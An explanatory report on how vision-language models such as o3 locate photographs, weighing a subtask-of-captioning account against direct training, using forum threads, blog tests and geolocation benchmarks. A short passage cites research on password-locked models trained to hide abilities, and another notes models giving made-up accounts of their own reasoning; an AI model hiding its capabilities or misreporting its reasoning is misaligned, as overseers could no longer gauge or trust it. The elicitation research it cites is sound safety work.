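# Can a model be prompted to use a skill it learned only as a subtask?

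## The argument and the terms it needs

Developers train general-purpose AI models largely by having them predict enormous quantities of text, much of it accompanied by images. The models can then do things that, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, nobody set out to teach them. One of these is photo location, which means estimating where a photograph was taken by using what it shows rather than location data in the file. One proposed explanation is that knowing the place helps a model predict a photograph's caption. On this account, training on captions teaches the model to work out places, and a user can later ask for the place directly.

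The explanation appeared in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people interested in AI. Joachim Bartosik (2025) opened the discussion on 3 May with *What's up with AI's vision*, which posed a puzzle drawn from two pieces he had just read. One was about GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View image was taken. In that piece, *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander tested o3, a model OpenAI had released that April, on one Street View image and several of his own old photographs that are not online. He stripped the metadata and mirrored the pictures. The model identified the right spot in Nepal from a photograph of rocks and a flag, but it failed on a dormitory room and a close-up of a lawn.

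In the other piece, published in *Research Notes*, an anonymous hobbyist had o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 play Pokémon Red from screenshots. Pokémon Red is a 1990s video game with coarse pixel graphics, and it begins in a bedroom with a staircase in the top right corner. The models usually headed for the bed or a potted plant, stated confidently that the stairs were there, and then wandered about for 50 to 70 actions or more. o3 went straight to the staircase on one of several tries, but on another it spent hundreds of actions in the room treating the bed as the stairs. Later models got much further, and *on getting unstuck* recounts how Claude eventually finished the game. Bartosik thought the failures were odd because he found the staircase much easier than the other task. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), which describes how o3 crops, zooms and rotates a picture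 while it reasons, acknowledges that o3 still made basic perception mistakes.

In a two-sentence reply, a user called Mis-Understandings remarks that people can tutor you in GeoGuessr but not in interpreting pixel art. The user adds that if the training data includes "even one blog" that goes through the process step by step, and the step is "routinely a useful subtask in image tasks", then the ability "can be directly elicited". The user considers the step useful because what a picture shows is correlated with where it was taken. The reply offers no experiment or citation, but it deserves attention because its claim is specific enough to be proved wrong.

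### The premises

A subtask, in what follows, is a step that helps with a larger task without being what the larger task asks for. The subtask account is the claim that if a skill is regularly useful as a subtask in the training data, a prompt can afterwards call it up directly. Spelled out for photographs, the argument goes:

1. Working out the place is often useful for predicting the captions and text that accompany images.
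2. Training on that material therefore builds the skill of working out the place.
3. A written guide in the training data, meaning a text that explains step by step how to do the task, ties the skill to a description of the task.
4. A prompt that describes the task can therefore call the skill up, though nobody trained the model on the task itself.

A skill's exposure is how often the training data contain images or passages where the skill helps prediction. For example, recognising where a photograph was taken helps a model predict the caption "Fishing boats at low tide, Whitby". A model that recognises the Yorkshire coast from the roofs, the cliffs or the type of boat can narrow the town to a few candidates, while one that can't must spread its probability over every harbour town it has read about. Recognising the place helps even when the caption names no town, because the place affects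 which words are likely, including the local name for the boats, the language of the text and the fish mentioned.

Each step can fail separately. Whether a skill is useful is a fact about the data that someone could in principle measure. But a model may not learn a useful skill if it finds an easier way to make the same prediction. For example, if the paragraph above the picture already mentions Whitby, the model can copy the name without using the cliffs in the picture. A model might also learn to use the place when predicting captions and still be unable to report it when asked.

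Premise 3, about the guide, is the shakiest as an account of what Mis-Understandings meant. The comment does not say what the blog contributes, and the premise is only one reading, on which the guide acts as a label that connects words like "where is this?" to something the model already does. A guide could also teach part of the skill. Willison (2025) drew attention to comments by SamPatt, a competitive GeoGuessr player, in a discussion of how Street View images reveal their region through the way Google shot them, which a model could hardly learn from holiday captions. Or the guide could supply a procedure that the model follows in writing before it answers. The remark about tutors even allows a reading on which the blog contributes nothing to the skill and merely shows that the task breaks down into steps people can explain. Removing every guide from the data would help distinguish these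 readings. If the guides had served only as a label, the model should still locate photographs well once a few examples made the task clear, whereas if they had taught it how to do the task, it should be less accurate without them however anyone asked.

The comment also leaves a logical gap. As worded, it states conditions under which a prompt can elicit a skill, but it doesn't explain why prompting should fail when those conditions do not hold, which is what the Pokémon half of the puzzle requires. To cover both halves, one has to add the converse claim that prompts will usually fail to elicit a skill that seldom helps prediction and that no guide describes. The anonymous hobbyist's observations fit this reasonably well. All three models had learned in training that the player meets Professor Oak, an early character, in the grass north of the first town, so their training data evidently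 included text about the game. But text about where to go in a game need not explain how to tell a staircase from a bed in a tile a few pixels wide.

### How a model is trained and used

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, divides model development into stages, two of which matter here. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty, which training tries to reduce, is the negative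 natural logarithm of that probability. If recognising the coast raises the probability of "Whitby" from one in a thousand to one in ten, the penalty on that word falls from about 6.9 to 2.3. Training encourages the model to recognise the coast only through this lower penalty. A vision-language model, such as o3, takes both images and text as input and answers in text.

In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model further on instructions with good answers, on human judgements of which answer is better, or on tasks whose answers a program can check, rewarding the right ones. The last method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits photo location well because a program can check the model's answer against a photograph's known coordinates. Below, "task-specific training" means training on examples that pose the task itself and reward the right answer. *Vision-Language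 Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026) gives an example for photo location. The researchers trained an existing vision-language model on 500,000 samples containing images, written reasoning and coordinates, then used another 200,000 samples for reinforcement learning with a reward that depended partly on the distance between the model's answer and the true point.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, here usually on a small set of examples. It changes the model's weights, while prompting leaves them unchanged. A prompt is the text, and perhaps the image, that a user gives the model. A zero-shot prompt asks the question without worked examples, and a few-shot prompt shows a few solved cases first.

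*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gave early evidence that pretraining alone can yield skills usable from a zero-shot prompt. It tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web text, on reading comprehension, summarisation, translation and question answering. It suggested that such models learn tasks from "naturally occurring demonstrations", stretches of ordinary text in which someone is doing the task. The subtask account goes further, since it also covers skills that help a model predict its training data even if the data never show anyone using them. The two ideas are hard to separate for photo location. A holiday photo captioned "Lisbon, 2014" supports the subtask account as an example of exposure, but it is also very nearly a demonstration of the task, lacking only the question. One participant in Bartosik's thread, brambleboy,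 had such captions in mind when noting that the web has many dull photographs with their locations attached and far fewer labelled screenshots of pixel-art games.

### Four degrees of access

A model may have a skill that a given prompt does not bring out. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early programming model Codex, defines capability in a way that allows for this. Under its definition, a model is capable of task X if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or "model surgery" can get it to do X, provided the technique draws on abilities the model already has and adds no new ones. A model is also capable of X if it can do another task Y and we know it needs X to do so.

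That last clause is close to the subtask idea and helps show where the idea is open to challenge. Knowing the place helps a model predict captions but isn't strictly necessary, so success at captions is weaker evidence than the definition requires. The Codex paper's use of "capable" also includes latent capacities, whereas Mis-Understandings claimed that the ability can be elicited *directly*. Getting from a latent capacity to direct elicitation requires an argument that distinguishes four degrees of access.

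A skill is directly accessible if the model uses it when given a plain prompt that names the task, with no worked examples and no further training. This is the easiest kind of access. Bartosik reported that o3 identified the right neighbourhood of Lisbon from one of his own photographs after a single short sentence told it that it was playing GeoGuessr and asked where the picture was from.

The next group is skills that appear only when the prompt includes worked examples. The examples may show the model which of several things the user wants, or what form the answer should take. In that case the model probably already had the skill, and the prompt without examples failed to elicit it. This isn't certain, because a model can also learn a simple task from the examples themselves.

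Other skills emerge only after brief fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability in full without the password. It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has recovered a skill or taught it, because enough fine-tuning will teach the model the skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for distinguishing the two, but in practice researchers mostly judge by how little data was needed.

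The least accessible skills show up only when researchers read or alter the model's internal activity. To read it, they might train a small classifier to test whether the activity encodes the country, whatever the model answers. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes cases where fine-tuning had put a kind of wrapper over an older skill. When the researchers altered the model to remove the wrapper, it did well on its original task again. More than one kind of access may work for the same skill. The method in *ELICIT* (2024) stores patterns of internal activity for known tasks and feeds them back into the model. This raised scores by an average of 11.4% over a zero-shot prompt across 20 tasks, and in some cases matched a prompt with 16 worked examples.

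A latent skill is one that the model has learned but does not show under the prompts tried so far, and elicitation is the work of getting the model to show it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents elicitation, which can involve anything from careful prompts to outside tools, as a way to avoid underestimating what a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* reports that people have drawn latent abilities out of models long after the models were released. So a failed prompt is poor evidence that a skill is missing, and this applies to the staircase too.

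### Three rival explanations

One rival explanation is task-specific training. In the thread, Garrett Baker proposed "the boring hypothesis" that the developer trained o3 to locate pictures but did not train it to locate objects in pixel art. This is plausible. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two vision-language models from another developer, lists "GeoGuess" among the domains in which training rewarded correct answers. No such document exists for OpenAI. The news site heise, in *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, noted that the company's announcement did not mention locating photographs, and that earlier models could already do it less precisely. It would be strong evidence for Baker's hypothesis if a model located photographs poorly after pretraining and well after post-training that included the task. CLIP, an older OpenAI model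 trained to match images with their captions, is evidence that such training isn't *necessary*, since *GeoLocSFT* (2025) credits it with notable zero-shot ability at locating photographs.

Another participant, johnswentworth, asked whether the test images might come from a collection that the model had seen in training, such as Street View. This report calls that possibility the explanation from memorised places. The unpublished pictures that Alexander and Bartosik used rule out the simplest version, in which the model recognises the exact photograph. But many trekkers photograph the slopes above Gorak Shep, and a model could match a new picture of them to old ones without any general grasp of how landscapes vary. This explanation would be more likely if the model were accurate at much-photographed spots but far less accurate a few valleys away, where the vegetation, rock and buildings are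 the same but few people have published pictures.

The general ability explanation is that o3 locates photographs well because it is good at most things. Alexander leaned towards this view, concluding that the model used cues a person could follow and was "just very, very smart". If the explanation is right, photo-location scores should rise and fall with scores on unrelated tasks from one model to the next, and exposure should make no further difference. Bartosik's puzzle, in which the same model did much worse on the easier-looking task, is weaker evidence against this view than it seems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", with failures at basic tasks alongside success at hard ones, and finding the stairs in a game involves more than seeing them. Ryan Greenblatt, replying in the thread, attributed the trouble to general visual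 understanding, especially where a model must infer something from what it sees, such as where to walk.

More than one of these explanations can be partly true. One participant, faul_sname, thought the most likely explanation was that o3 gained the skill from caption prediction and that later reinforcement turned it into a habit. The subtask account would then be right about where the skill came from but incomplete about why it is so easy to call up. Unlike its three rivals, the subtask account predicts that among models of similar general ability and with no training on the task, skill at locating unfamiliar places should grow with the number of training examples in which knowing the place helped.

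## How well models locate photographs, and what prompt it takes

The subtask account is meant to explain why a plain prompt can get a model to locate a photograph. That is worth explaining only if models do it well and don't need elaborate instructions. In the spring of 2025, most of the evidence on both points came from private tests, many of which used the same very long prompt. Researchers have since run larger comparisons, including one that tested the prompt itself.

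### Tests on private photographs

The craze began when the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a kite over an empty beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Scott Alexander used her prompt for his own tests. Of the six results in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the one for the Nepal photograph was the best. For a Street View image of flat grassland on the border of Texas and New Mexico, o3 answered "Llano Estacado", a region some 300 miles long that contains the spot. When Alexander asked for a point, it chose one 110 miles away. It identified a brown rectangle of river, cropped from a photograph of the Mekong in Thailand, as the Ganges, and ranked the Mekong fourth. When Alexander told it in a new session that the picture dated from 2008, it ranked the Mekong first but chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one.

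Alexander's sixth picture, a bonus, showed his old house in Westland, Michigan. It contained far more clues to its location than the grassland picture, but o3 placed it in Richfield, Minnesota, and gave a probability of about 70% to the surrounding metropolitan area. Alexander looked up the street o3 had named and found that it closely resembled his old neighbourhood.

Alexander collected reports from many readers who tried their own pictures in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader, Torches Together, tested five pictures. o3 identified the exact French town square in one after more than fifteen minutes, but in another it mistook mountains in Kyrgyzstan for Colorado, over 6,000 km away. Another reader, Vadim, used unpublished pictures of Siberian streets. o3 recognised Russia when a picture showed Russian writing or a flag. Without those clues, it sometimes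 got the country wrong, and even when it got the country right, its guess was usually thousands of kilometres off.

Disordered Fermion ran the most thorough of these tests, giving o3 ten photographs in separate sessions with Piper's prompt. Four answers were right or within about 3 km: a valley in Jerusalem, a resort in Costa Rica, a fort in Maryland and an old car factory in Detroit. Three were between 230 and 760 km off. In the other three, o3 placed central Illinois in Japan, Buffalo in South Wales and a New Jersey amusement park in southern California. Fermion concluded that o3 did very well on tourist destinations, where people take a lot of pictures. Alexander thought this was the best rule of thumb in the thread, since his trail in Nepal and Piper's beach both attract visitors and his Michigan street does not. He then tried two more mountains, and o3 recognised the upper slopes of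 Mount Fuji but missed Mount Olympus in Greece. When he supplied the full photograph of Olympus, o3 named it as its third guess.

The rule is plausible, but it is based on a few dozen pictures and people formed it after seeing the results. Fermion's own list contains exceptions. Amusement parks draw crowds, and so does Gatlinburg, Tennessee, which o3 missed by 230 km.

The pattern also has two possible causes that these tests can't separate. A reader called Rappatoni objected that anyone shown a fantasy flag among Himalayan rocks would guess somewhere near Everest, because that is where people go to plant flags. Alexander replied that o3 had reasoned about the trail to Everest Base Camp, not the camp itself. The trail passes through Gorak Shep and runs close to where he took the picture. But the objection applies more widely, because a model that learns from captions can learn where people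 take photographs as well as what places look like. If it guesses popular places whenever it is unsure, it will be right at those places and wrong elsewhere, even if it reads every landscape equally well. Torches Together's other errors look a little like this, since o3 took a park in Rome for one in Barcelona and an Albanian forest for a Catalan one.

GeoGuessr player Sam Patterson played o3 head to head over five rounds. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 won narrowly. It made the better guess in only two rounds, but in those it came much closer. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson as saying that o3 got all five countries right and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the location. He also planted false GPS coordinates in the image files. o3 read them, noted that they pointed to suburban Bangkok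 while the scene looked like Andean coffee country, and disregarded them. This makes it hard to attribute its success to hidden location data.

Alexander was not sure the match showed much, because about half the images had legible place names and Patterson had not used Piper's prompt. The second reason matters only if the prompt made a large difference.

### What the long prompt added

Whenever o3 got a picture wrong, Piper asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the answer to her prompt. The prompt tells the model to list raw observations before interpreting them, to consider climate, landforms, buildings and road furniture separately, and to list five candidate locations, with the first and last at least 160 km apart. It also explains how to estimate latitude from the length of a shadow. Piper said that the prompt improved o3's performance markedly, and others repeated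 the claim. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, reported her as saying that o3 needs the prompt to play really well.

If that were so, the skill would not be directly accessible in the sense defined above, because users would have to supply a method as well as name the task. Sean Goedecke tested this in 2026 in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. He collected 200 images from Wikimedia Commons, the nature site iNaturalist, and Geograph, which covers Britain and Ireland. Most showed roads and landscapes, and twelve were indoor scenes. He ran o3 on all of them twice, once with a basic prompt and once with Piper's, which was about ten times as long. He also ran two newer OpenAI models with the basic prompt.

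| Run | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, basic prompt | 83.2 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102.3 km | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, basic prompt | 163.3 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5, basic prompt | 156.5 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

The last three columns count images out of 200. The basic prompt did slightly better on most measures, including the mean error, which was 441 km against 482 km. These results don't show that the manual did harm. At the 100 km mark the two runs differ by ten images, or five percentage points, and if they are treated as independent samples of 200, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The figures do rule out the marked improvement that Piper reported, at least for pictures like these.

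This is good evidence for direct access. A short request was enough to get o3 within 100 km on more than half the images, and adding a detailed manual brought no measurable improvement. o3 thought for only about one second longer on average with the manual. Either the model already does something equivalent when someone asks where a picture is from, or the manual's method doesn't matter much to how it reaches an answer. Similar manuals in the training data may still have helped create the skill, since a model that had learned from them would gain little from reading another.

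Goedecke's explanation of the earlier enthusiasm is persuasive. If a model is already good at a task, someone who adds an elaborate prompt will still get good results and will credit the prompt. Asking the model whether the changes helped reinforces the mistake, because models readily generate made-up accounts of their own reasoning, and their answers nearly always confirm that a change was useful. The only way to find out whether the prompt helps is to run the same images with and without it. This took Goedecke about six hours and cost $15.

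The study's images are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training together with their locations. Goedecke argued that the models would then have done better, and that comparing the prompts would still be useful. The first point is fair for exact matches. The second is only partly right, because if o3 recognised a picture, neither prompt could change its answer much, and a large share of such pictures would hide a real difference between the prompts.

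He also ran each prompt only once, on a collection he assembled himself, and nobody else seems to have repeated the test. The photographs from Geograph raise every model's score at the wider distances, because any guess in roughly the right part of Britain falls within 500 km. Piper wrote her prompt for a conversation in which the model stops halfway, waits for the user's approval and then searches property listings and holiday pictures. If the benchmark took a single answer per image, the model had little chance to follow the second half of the prompt.

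Some evidence from the internal activity of other models suggests that naming the task matters even if a manual doesn't. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a simple predictor to recover a photograph's coordinates from a model's internal activity, and compared five kinds of prompt, including no text, twenty random tokens, and a request to guess the latitude and longitude. On average, the predictor did better in the models' later layers when the prompt asked about location. Random text produced no such gain, so the effect doesn't come just from having words to process.

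GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out about a year after o3 and are stronger at most things, yet their median errors were nearly twice as large as o3's. If the skill simply followed general ability, it ought to have improved. GPT-5.5 still got within 500 km on 161 of the 200 images, so it is too strong to conclude, as Goedecke did, that whatever made o3 good at this had not carried over.

### Twenty-three models in Street View

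*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested far more models, in a setting closer to the actual game. The model starts at a point in an offline copy of Street View and sees nothing until it uses a tool. It can turn or tilt the camera, zoom, and step to a neighbouring viewpoint, but it can't search the web or look anything up on a map. It may take up to 40 steps and then gets a final chance to answer. Each step is one response, which can contain several tool calls. All 23 models received the same prompt, which names the task, describes the scoring and permits "I do not know" as an answer.

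In 122 of the 282 tasks, the model has to give the coordinates of its starting point. Of these, 80 use locations the researchers picked themselves, excluding any whose first view showed a famous landmark. They call this the synthetic split, although the places are real. The other 42 are rounds from the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cup finals.

GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points a round and doesn't publish its rule. Mao and colleagues use a formula that players have worked out, in which points decay exponentially with distance. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the same kind of curve for GeoBench, another test based on the game. If *d* is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true point, the score is

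S(d) = 5000 × exp(−10d / D),

where D is 14,917 km for the world map, the diagonal of the smallest latitude–longitude rectangle that contains it. A guess that misses by 207 km gives 10 × 207 / 14,917 = 0.1388. The exponential of −0.1388 is 0.8704, and multiplying by 5,000 gives 4,352 points. The score halves with roughly every 1,034 km.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best average score of any model on the championship rounds, equivalent to a miss of 207 km. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. The 207 km is the distance that would earn the model's average score, not its average error, and a few bad rounds can increase it greatly. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no answer in two of the 42 rounds and scored zero for them. On the other 40 it averaged 4,570 points, equivalent to 134 km, and its median round scored 4,923, equivalent to about 23 km.

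The comparison with the experts is rough because each side had an advantage. The model had no time limit, while the experts had one minute per round, but the experts placed their guesses on a map and the model had to produce coordinates from memory. The better of two guesses is also harder to match than a single expert's. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) find in *GeoRC* that large closed models such as Gemini and GPT-5 rival expert players at locating scenes but explain their answers less well.

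Of the 23 models, 19 scored higher on the researchers' own locations than on the championship rounds, which suggests that they hadn't learned the championship answers from the broadcasts. The best models also didn't need to move around looking for signposts. When the researchers took away the ability to move, Claude Opus 4.8's score on the championship rounds rose to 4,646 points. In those runs it never tilted the camera, and it typically looked at less than a third of what was visible from its position.

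Another part of the benchmark, which resembles the staircase in Pokémon, asks the model to find, read or count something near the starting point, such as the third-floor patios on a building. No model got more than 35% of these right. Skill at coordinates only weakly predicted skill at finding objects, with a rank correlation of 0.39 across the 23 models (95% interval from about zero to 0.69). GPT-5.4 came third at coordinates on the synthetic split but tied for 18th at finding objects. Bartosik noticed this mismatch in o3, and it seems to be common. The mismatch doesn't show whether the models fail to see the patios or fail to walk to them, but in four models whose failures the researchers classified, poor navigation was a more common cause than poor vision.

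### Missing answers and wrong answers

Most of the spread between models on the coordinate tasks comes from whether they answer. Across all the models, 45.7% of championship rounds and 38.6% of synthetic rounds scored zero. Since the formula gives any guess more than zero points, these are almost all rounds without a usable answer. In about a fifth of rounds on each split the model used up its 40 steps and still didn't answer when asked. In another 19.0% of championship rounds and 14.6% of synthetic ones it declined to guess. The synthetic rounds show how much this matters:

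| Model | Mean over all 80 rounds | Rounds scoring zero | Mean over the remaining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4550 | 2 | 4666 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4221 | 0 | 4221 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3164 | 29 | 4963 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2956 | 6 | 3196 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1547 | 52 | 4419 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1243 | 57 | 4324 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1125 | 62 | 4999 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 score far lower than Qwen3.6-Plus in the first column, but all their zeros were refusals to guess. On the rounds they did answer, they beat GPT-5.4, which answered all 80. Qwen3.6-Plus nearly always answered and was often far off. A model shows that it is unable to locate a photograph when it makes a serious attempt and gets it badly wrong, not when it answers "I do not know" or runs out of steps while still walking around.

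The last column has its own bias, because each model's average covers only the rounds it answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4,999 points correspond to an error of 200 metres, which is too precise to come from judging vegetation. It probably answered only when it had found something decisive, such as a sign with a street name. It would have done worse on the other 62 rounds if it had guessed, but how much worse is unknown. Mao and colleagues treat these averages as a diagnostic and do not rank the models by them.

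Changing the test conditions helps explain the zeros. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept running out of steps. When the researchers removed its ability to move, its championship score rose from 1,698 to 3,939, a gain that can't have come from learning more geography. Kimi K2.5 declined to guess 47 times across the two splits. With web search it declined only four times, and its championship score nearly doubled to 3,999, though the searches may also have supplied information.

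*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports results for GPT-5.2, which came within 2,000 km on 77% of the images in Im2GPS3k, a standard set of 3,000 photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr. It must therefore have answered for at least 77% of the images, whereas it answered in only 23 of the 80 synthetic Street View rounds. In the same comparison, Gemini 3 Flash got within 10 km on 18.5% of the images but within 2,000 km on only 29.2%. If it had merely been inaccurate, the second figure would be much higher. Most likely, most of its answers were missing or unreadable. That would fit its Street View results, where it ran out of steps on almost half the synthetic rounds and averaged 4,865 points on the rest.

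Refusals caused a similar problem in an earlier comparison of 25 models. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, asked each model for a "speculative guess" at the country, city, neighbourhood and exact spot. o3 failed to give usable coordinates 33.1% of the time. The smaller o4-mini failed 61.4% of the time, largely because it replied that it could not help. Yet o3 also had the highest accuracy at naming the country, at 77.5%. Both o3 figures can be right only if the country score leaves out the failures or if some replies named a country without giving coordinates. Either way, o3's 37% within 1 km on one of the datasets, against 61% for GPT-4.1, is a poor guide to which model is better at the task.

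In the subtask account, a refusal is evidence only about the last step, which is whether a prompt can call up a skill the model already has. Goedecke's result and these ones suggest that the wording and setting of a request affect whether a model answers more than they affect how accurate its answers are.

When a prompt forces a model to answer, the answer may depend more on the prompt than on the picture. *GeoContext* (2026) used a prompt that did not let the model abstain and gave it a reference point some distance from the true location. Claude Opus 5 got within 1 km in 52.6% of trials and a small Qwen model in 30.6%, but the small model named the reference point in 42.3% of its responses.

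### Kinds of picture, regions and extra reasoning

In Grainge and colleagues' tests, accuracy varied more between datasets than between the leading models. GPT-4.1 got within 1 km on 61% of 1,000 pictures chosen to resemble social media posts, but on only 23.2% and 19.1% of the pictures in two Flickr collections. On 500 street views from around the world, including many rural ones, it got within even 100 km on only 11.6%. The researchers think the training data probably explains the gap. This agrees with what Alexander's readers noticed about tourist sites, but about 85% of the social media pictures contained writing, so the model may have located some of them by reading a restaurant's name and remembering its address, which is a different skill from recognising a coastline.

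Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, took more care to exclude written clues, at least in part of EarthWhere, their benchmark of 810 images. For 500 panoramas, the model has to choose between four countries, neighbouring ones where possible. The researchers used other models to remove pictures with flags or revealing signs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, chose correctly 68.4% of the time. The strongest open-weight model scored 43.8%, and the other open-weight models did no better than chance.

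The remaining 310 images require the model to name the street or the exact point, and come from videos of people solving such puzzles. The 122 from YouTube are mainly of Europe and America, and the 188 from the Chinese site Bilibili are mainly of China. Where the answer was a set of coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search got within 1 km on 58% of the YouTube images and 2% of the Bilibili ones, and within 200 km on 86% and 53%. Every model tested did better on the YouTube images at 1 km. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias in the models, which is reasonable given its size, but the two sets also differ in who made the puzzles and how hard they meant them to be. Comparing the same type of scene across regions would be more convincing.

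EarthWhere also varied how much the models reasoned and whether they could search the web. On the country questions, neither consistently helped. Web access lowered accuracy by 1.7% on average and by 13.2% for GPT-4o. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high improved o3's accuracy by 1.3% and made GPT-5 slightly worse. At street level, where there was more to find, both helped a little. Search improved scores by a relative 6.5% or so, and raising effort from low to medium improved them by 14.0% on the Bilibili images and 5.9% on the YouTube ones. Going from medium to high brought no further improvement. In one case, GLM-4.5V identified the right territory and coastline but abandoned the correct answer as it continued reasoning.

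Including clues about the particular picture in the prompt did help fairly reliably. Annotators had listed the visual clues that solved each puzzle, and when the researchers put one to three of them before the question, scores generally rose, although GPT-4o's fell. People who had seen the solution chose these clues, whereas Piper's manual gives general advice about what to look for. It seems that the models can use a road marking or a type of fence to identify a country but sometimes fail to pick out the clue that matters.

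## Whether locating photographs was trained as a task

A short prompt is enough to get o3 to locate a photograph, but that would be unsurprising if OpenAI had trained it on the same task. Captions would then explain much less of this ability. OpenAI has not said which tasks it trained o3 on in post-training, so people have had to argue from the company's incentives and the model's behaviour. Other models, whose training is better documented, are more informative.

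### The argument from easy checking

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, argued in a comment reprinted by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI had probably trained o3 directly on locating photographs. Since about 2016, the year of the Go program AlphaGo, specialised systems have beaten people at narrow tasks when given enough examples, which can mean anywhere from ten thousand to billions. Stanford students had already built one that beat a professional GeoGuessr player. OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning on an enormous number of tasks, including some whose answers a program can check, and Kang assumed that the company was using every such task it could find. His rule of thumb was that if you can think of a task with an easily checked answer, OpenAI probably trained o3 on it.

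Photo location fits the rule well. Many phones and cameras record coordinates in the image file, so the web has millions of photographs labeled with their locations. In his 2026 lecture *Geolocation*, the computer vision researcher James Hays describes a system he and Alexei Efros built in 2008 from six million geotagged Flickr photographs. Guesses are also easy to score. The reward in *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* is the product of two numbers. The first falls smoothly as the guess gets farther from the true point. The second is zero unless the answer contains a single readable pair of coordinates, so a good guess that the program can't read gets no reward.

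Alexander hadn't thought of this and said it made sense. He wrote that laboratories want tasks that are hard to do, easy to check, available in bulk, and good for teaching reasoning that carries over to other things, and GeoGuessr meets these criteria.

The rule of thumb also covers tasks that o3 does badly. A program can check whether a Pokémon player has reached the staircase by reading the game's memory, but o3 spent hundreds of actions failing to get there. Thinking of a task also takes far less work than building a training exercise around it, and GeoGuessr is a fairly obscure game. Kang's argument makes direct training plausible, but it is a guess about OpenAI's priorities.

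Alexander also replied, citing results from DeepGuessr, a benchmark modelled on the game. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without writing out long reasoning first, did almost as well on it as the reasoning models. He expected that they had received less post-training, which probably didn't include GeoGuessr. The top scorer was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, with Gemini and o3 close behind. Gemini also beat o3 on GeoBench. If OpenAI did give o3 special training in location, that training didn't put it ahead of the company's older o1 or a competitor's Gemini.

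This is a good reply to the idea that large-scale reinforcement learning gave o3 the skill, but a weaker reply to the idea of direct training in general. Alexander called GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "base models", which usually means models fresh from pretraining. Both are finished chat models, and OpenAI hasn't published what their post-training contained either. All of these models might have learned from labelled photographs at some earlier stage. In Bartosik's thread, a user called purple fire thought it reasonable to assume that location data from image files had somehow reached the models, giving them a huge set of photographs paired with coordinates. There is no direct evidence for this, but it shows that "never trained as a task" could mean either that the developer never intended to train the skill or that the training data contained no examples of it. If a web page shows a photograph and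 then its coordinates, training on that page rewards the model for predicting the coordinates, even if the developer didn't intend this.

Researchers were testing general models on Street View images before o3's release. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025), which appeared two months earlier, used 1,602 views from random points near 1,563 cities in 88 countries. When the models could also consult Street View and make five guesses, larger ones usually did better. Because Street View has billions of images, the paper puts the chance that a model had already seen a particular view near zero. That seems right for the exact view, but training on Street View in bulk would have covered many of the same roads.

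Goedecke later found that two newer OpenAI models were worse than o3 at locating photographs. This favours Kang, as it would be expected if OpenAI had trained o3 on that task and then dropped the training. Other changes between the models could also have caused the decline.

### An unfinished sentence

The LessWrong user faul_sname looked for signs that o3 had been trained to locate photographs by testing what it does when it isn't asked a question. faul_sname sent o3 five landscape photographs from a phone, each with only the words "This picture was taken". In three of the five trials, o3 treated this as a request for the location and suggested a back road near Mount Shasta, a mountain in the fjords of East Iceland and the volcano Osorno in Chile. For a storm over some suburbs, o3 mentioned a possible site in southern California in its reasoning but discussed only the weather in its answer.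 For a snowy hillside, it mostly reported the date in the file name.

At first faul_sname took this as a sign that OpenAI had trained o3 on GeoGuessr itself. The model seemed to focus immediately on features such as soil colour and vegetation, and its reasoning often mentioned the game by name. faul_sname added in Bartosik's thread that the behaviour was much more common with pictures taken on or beside a road, as Street View pictures are.

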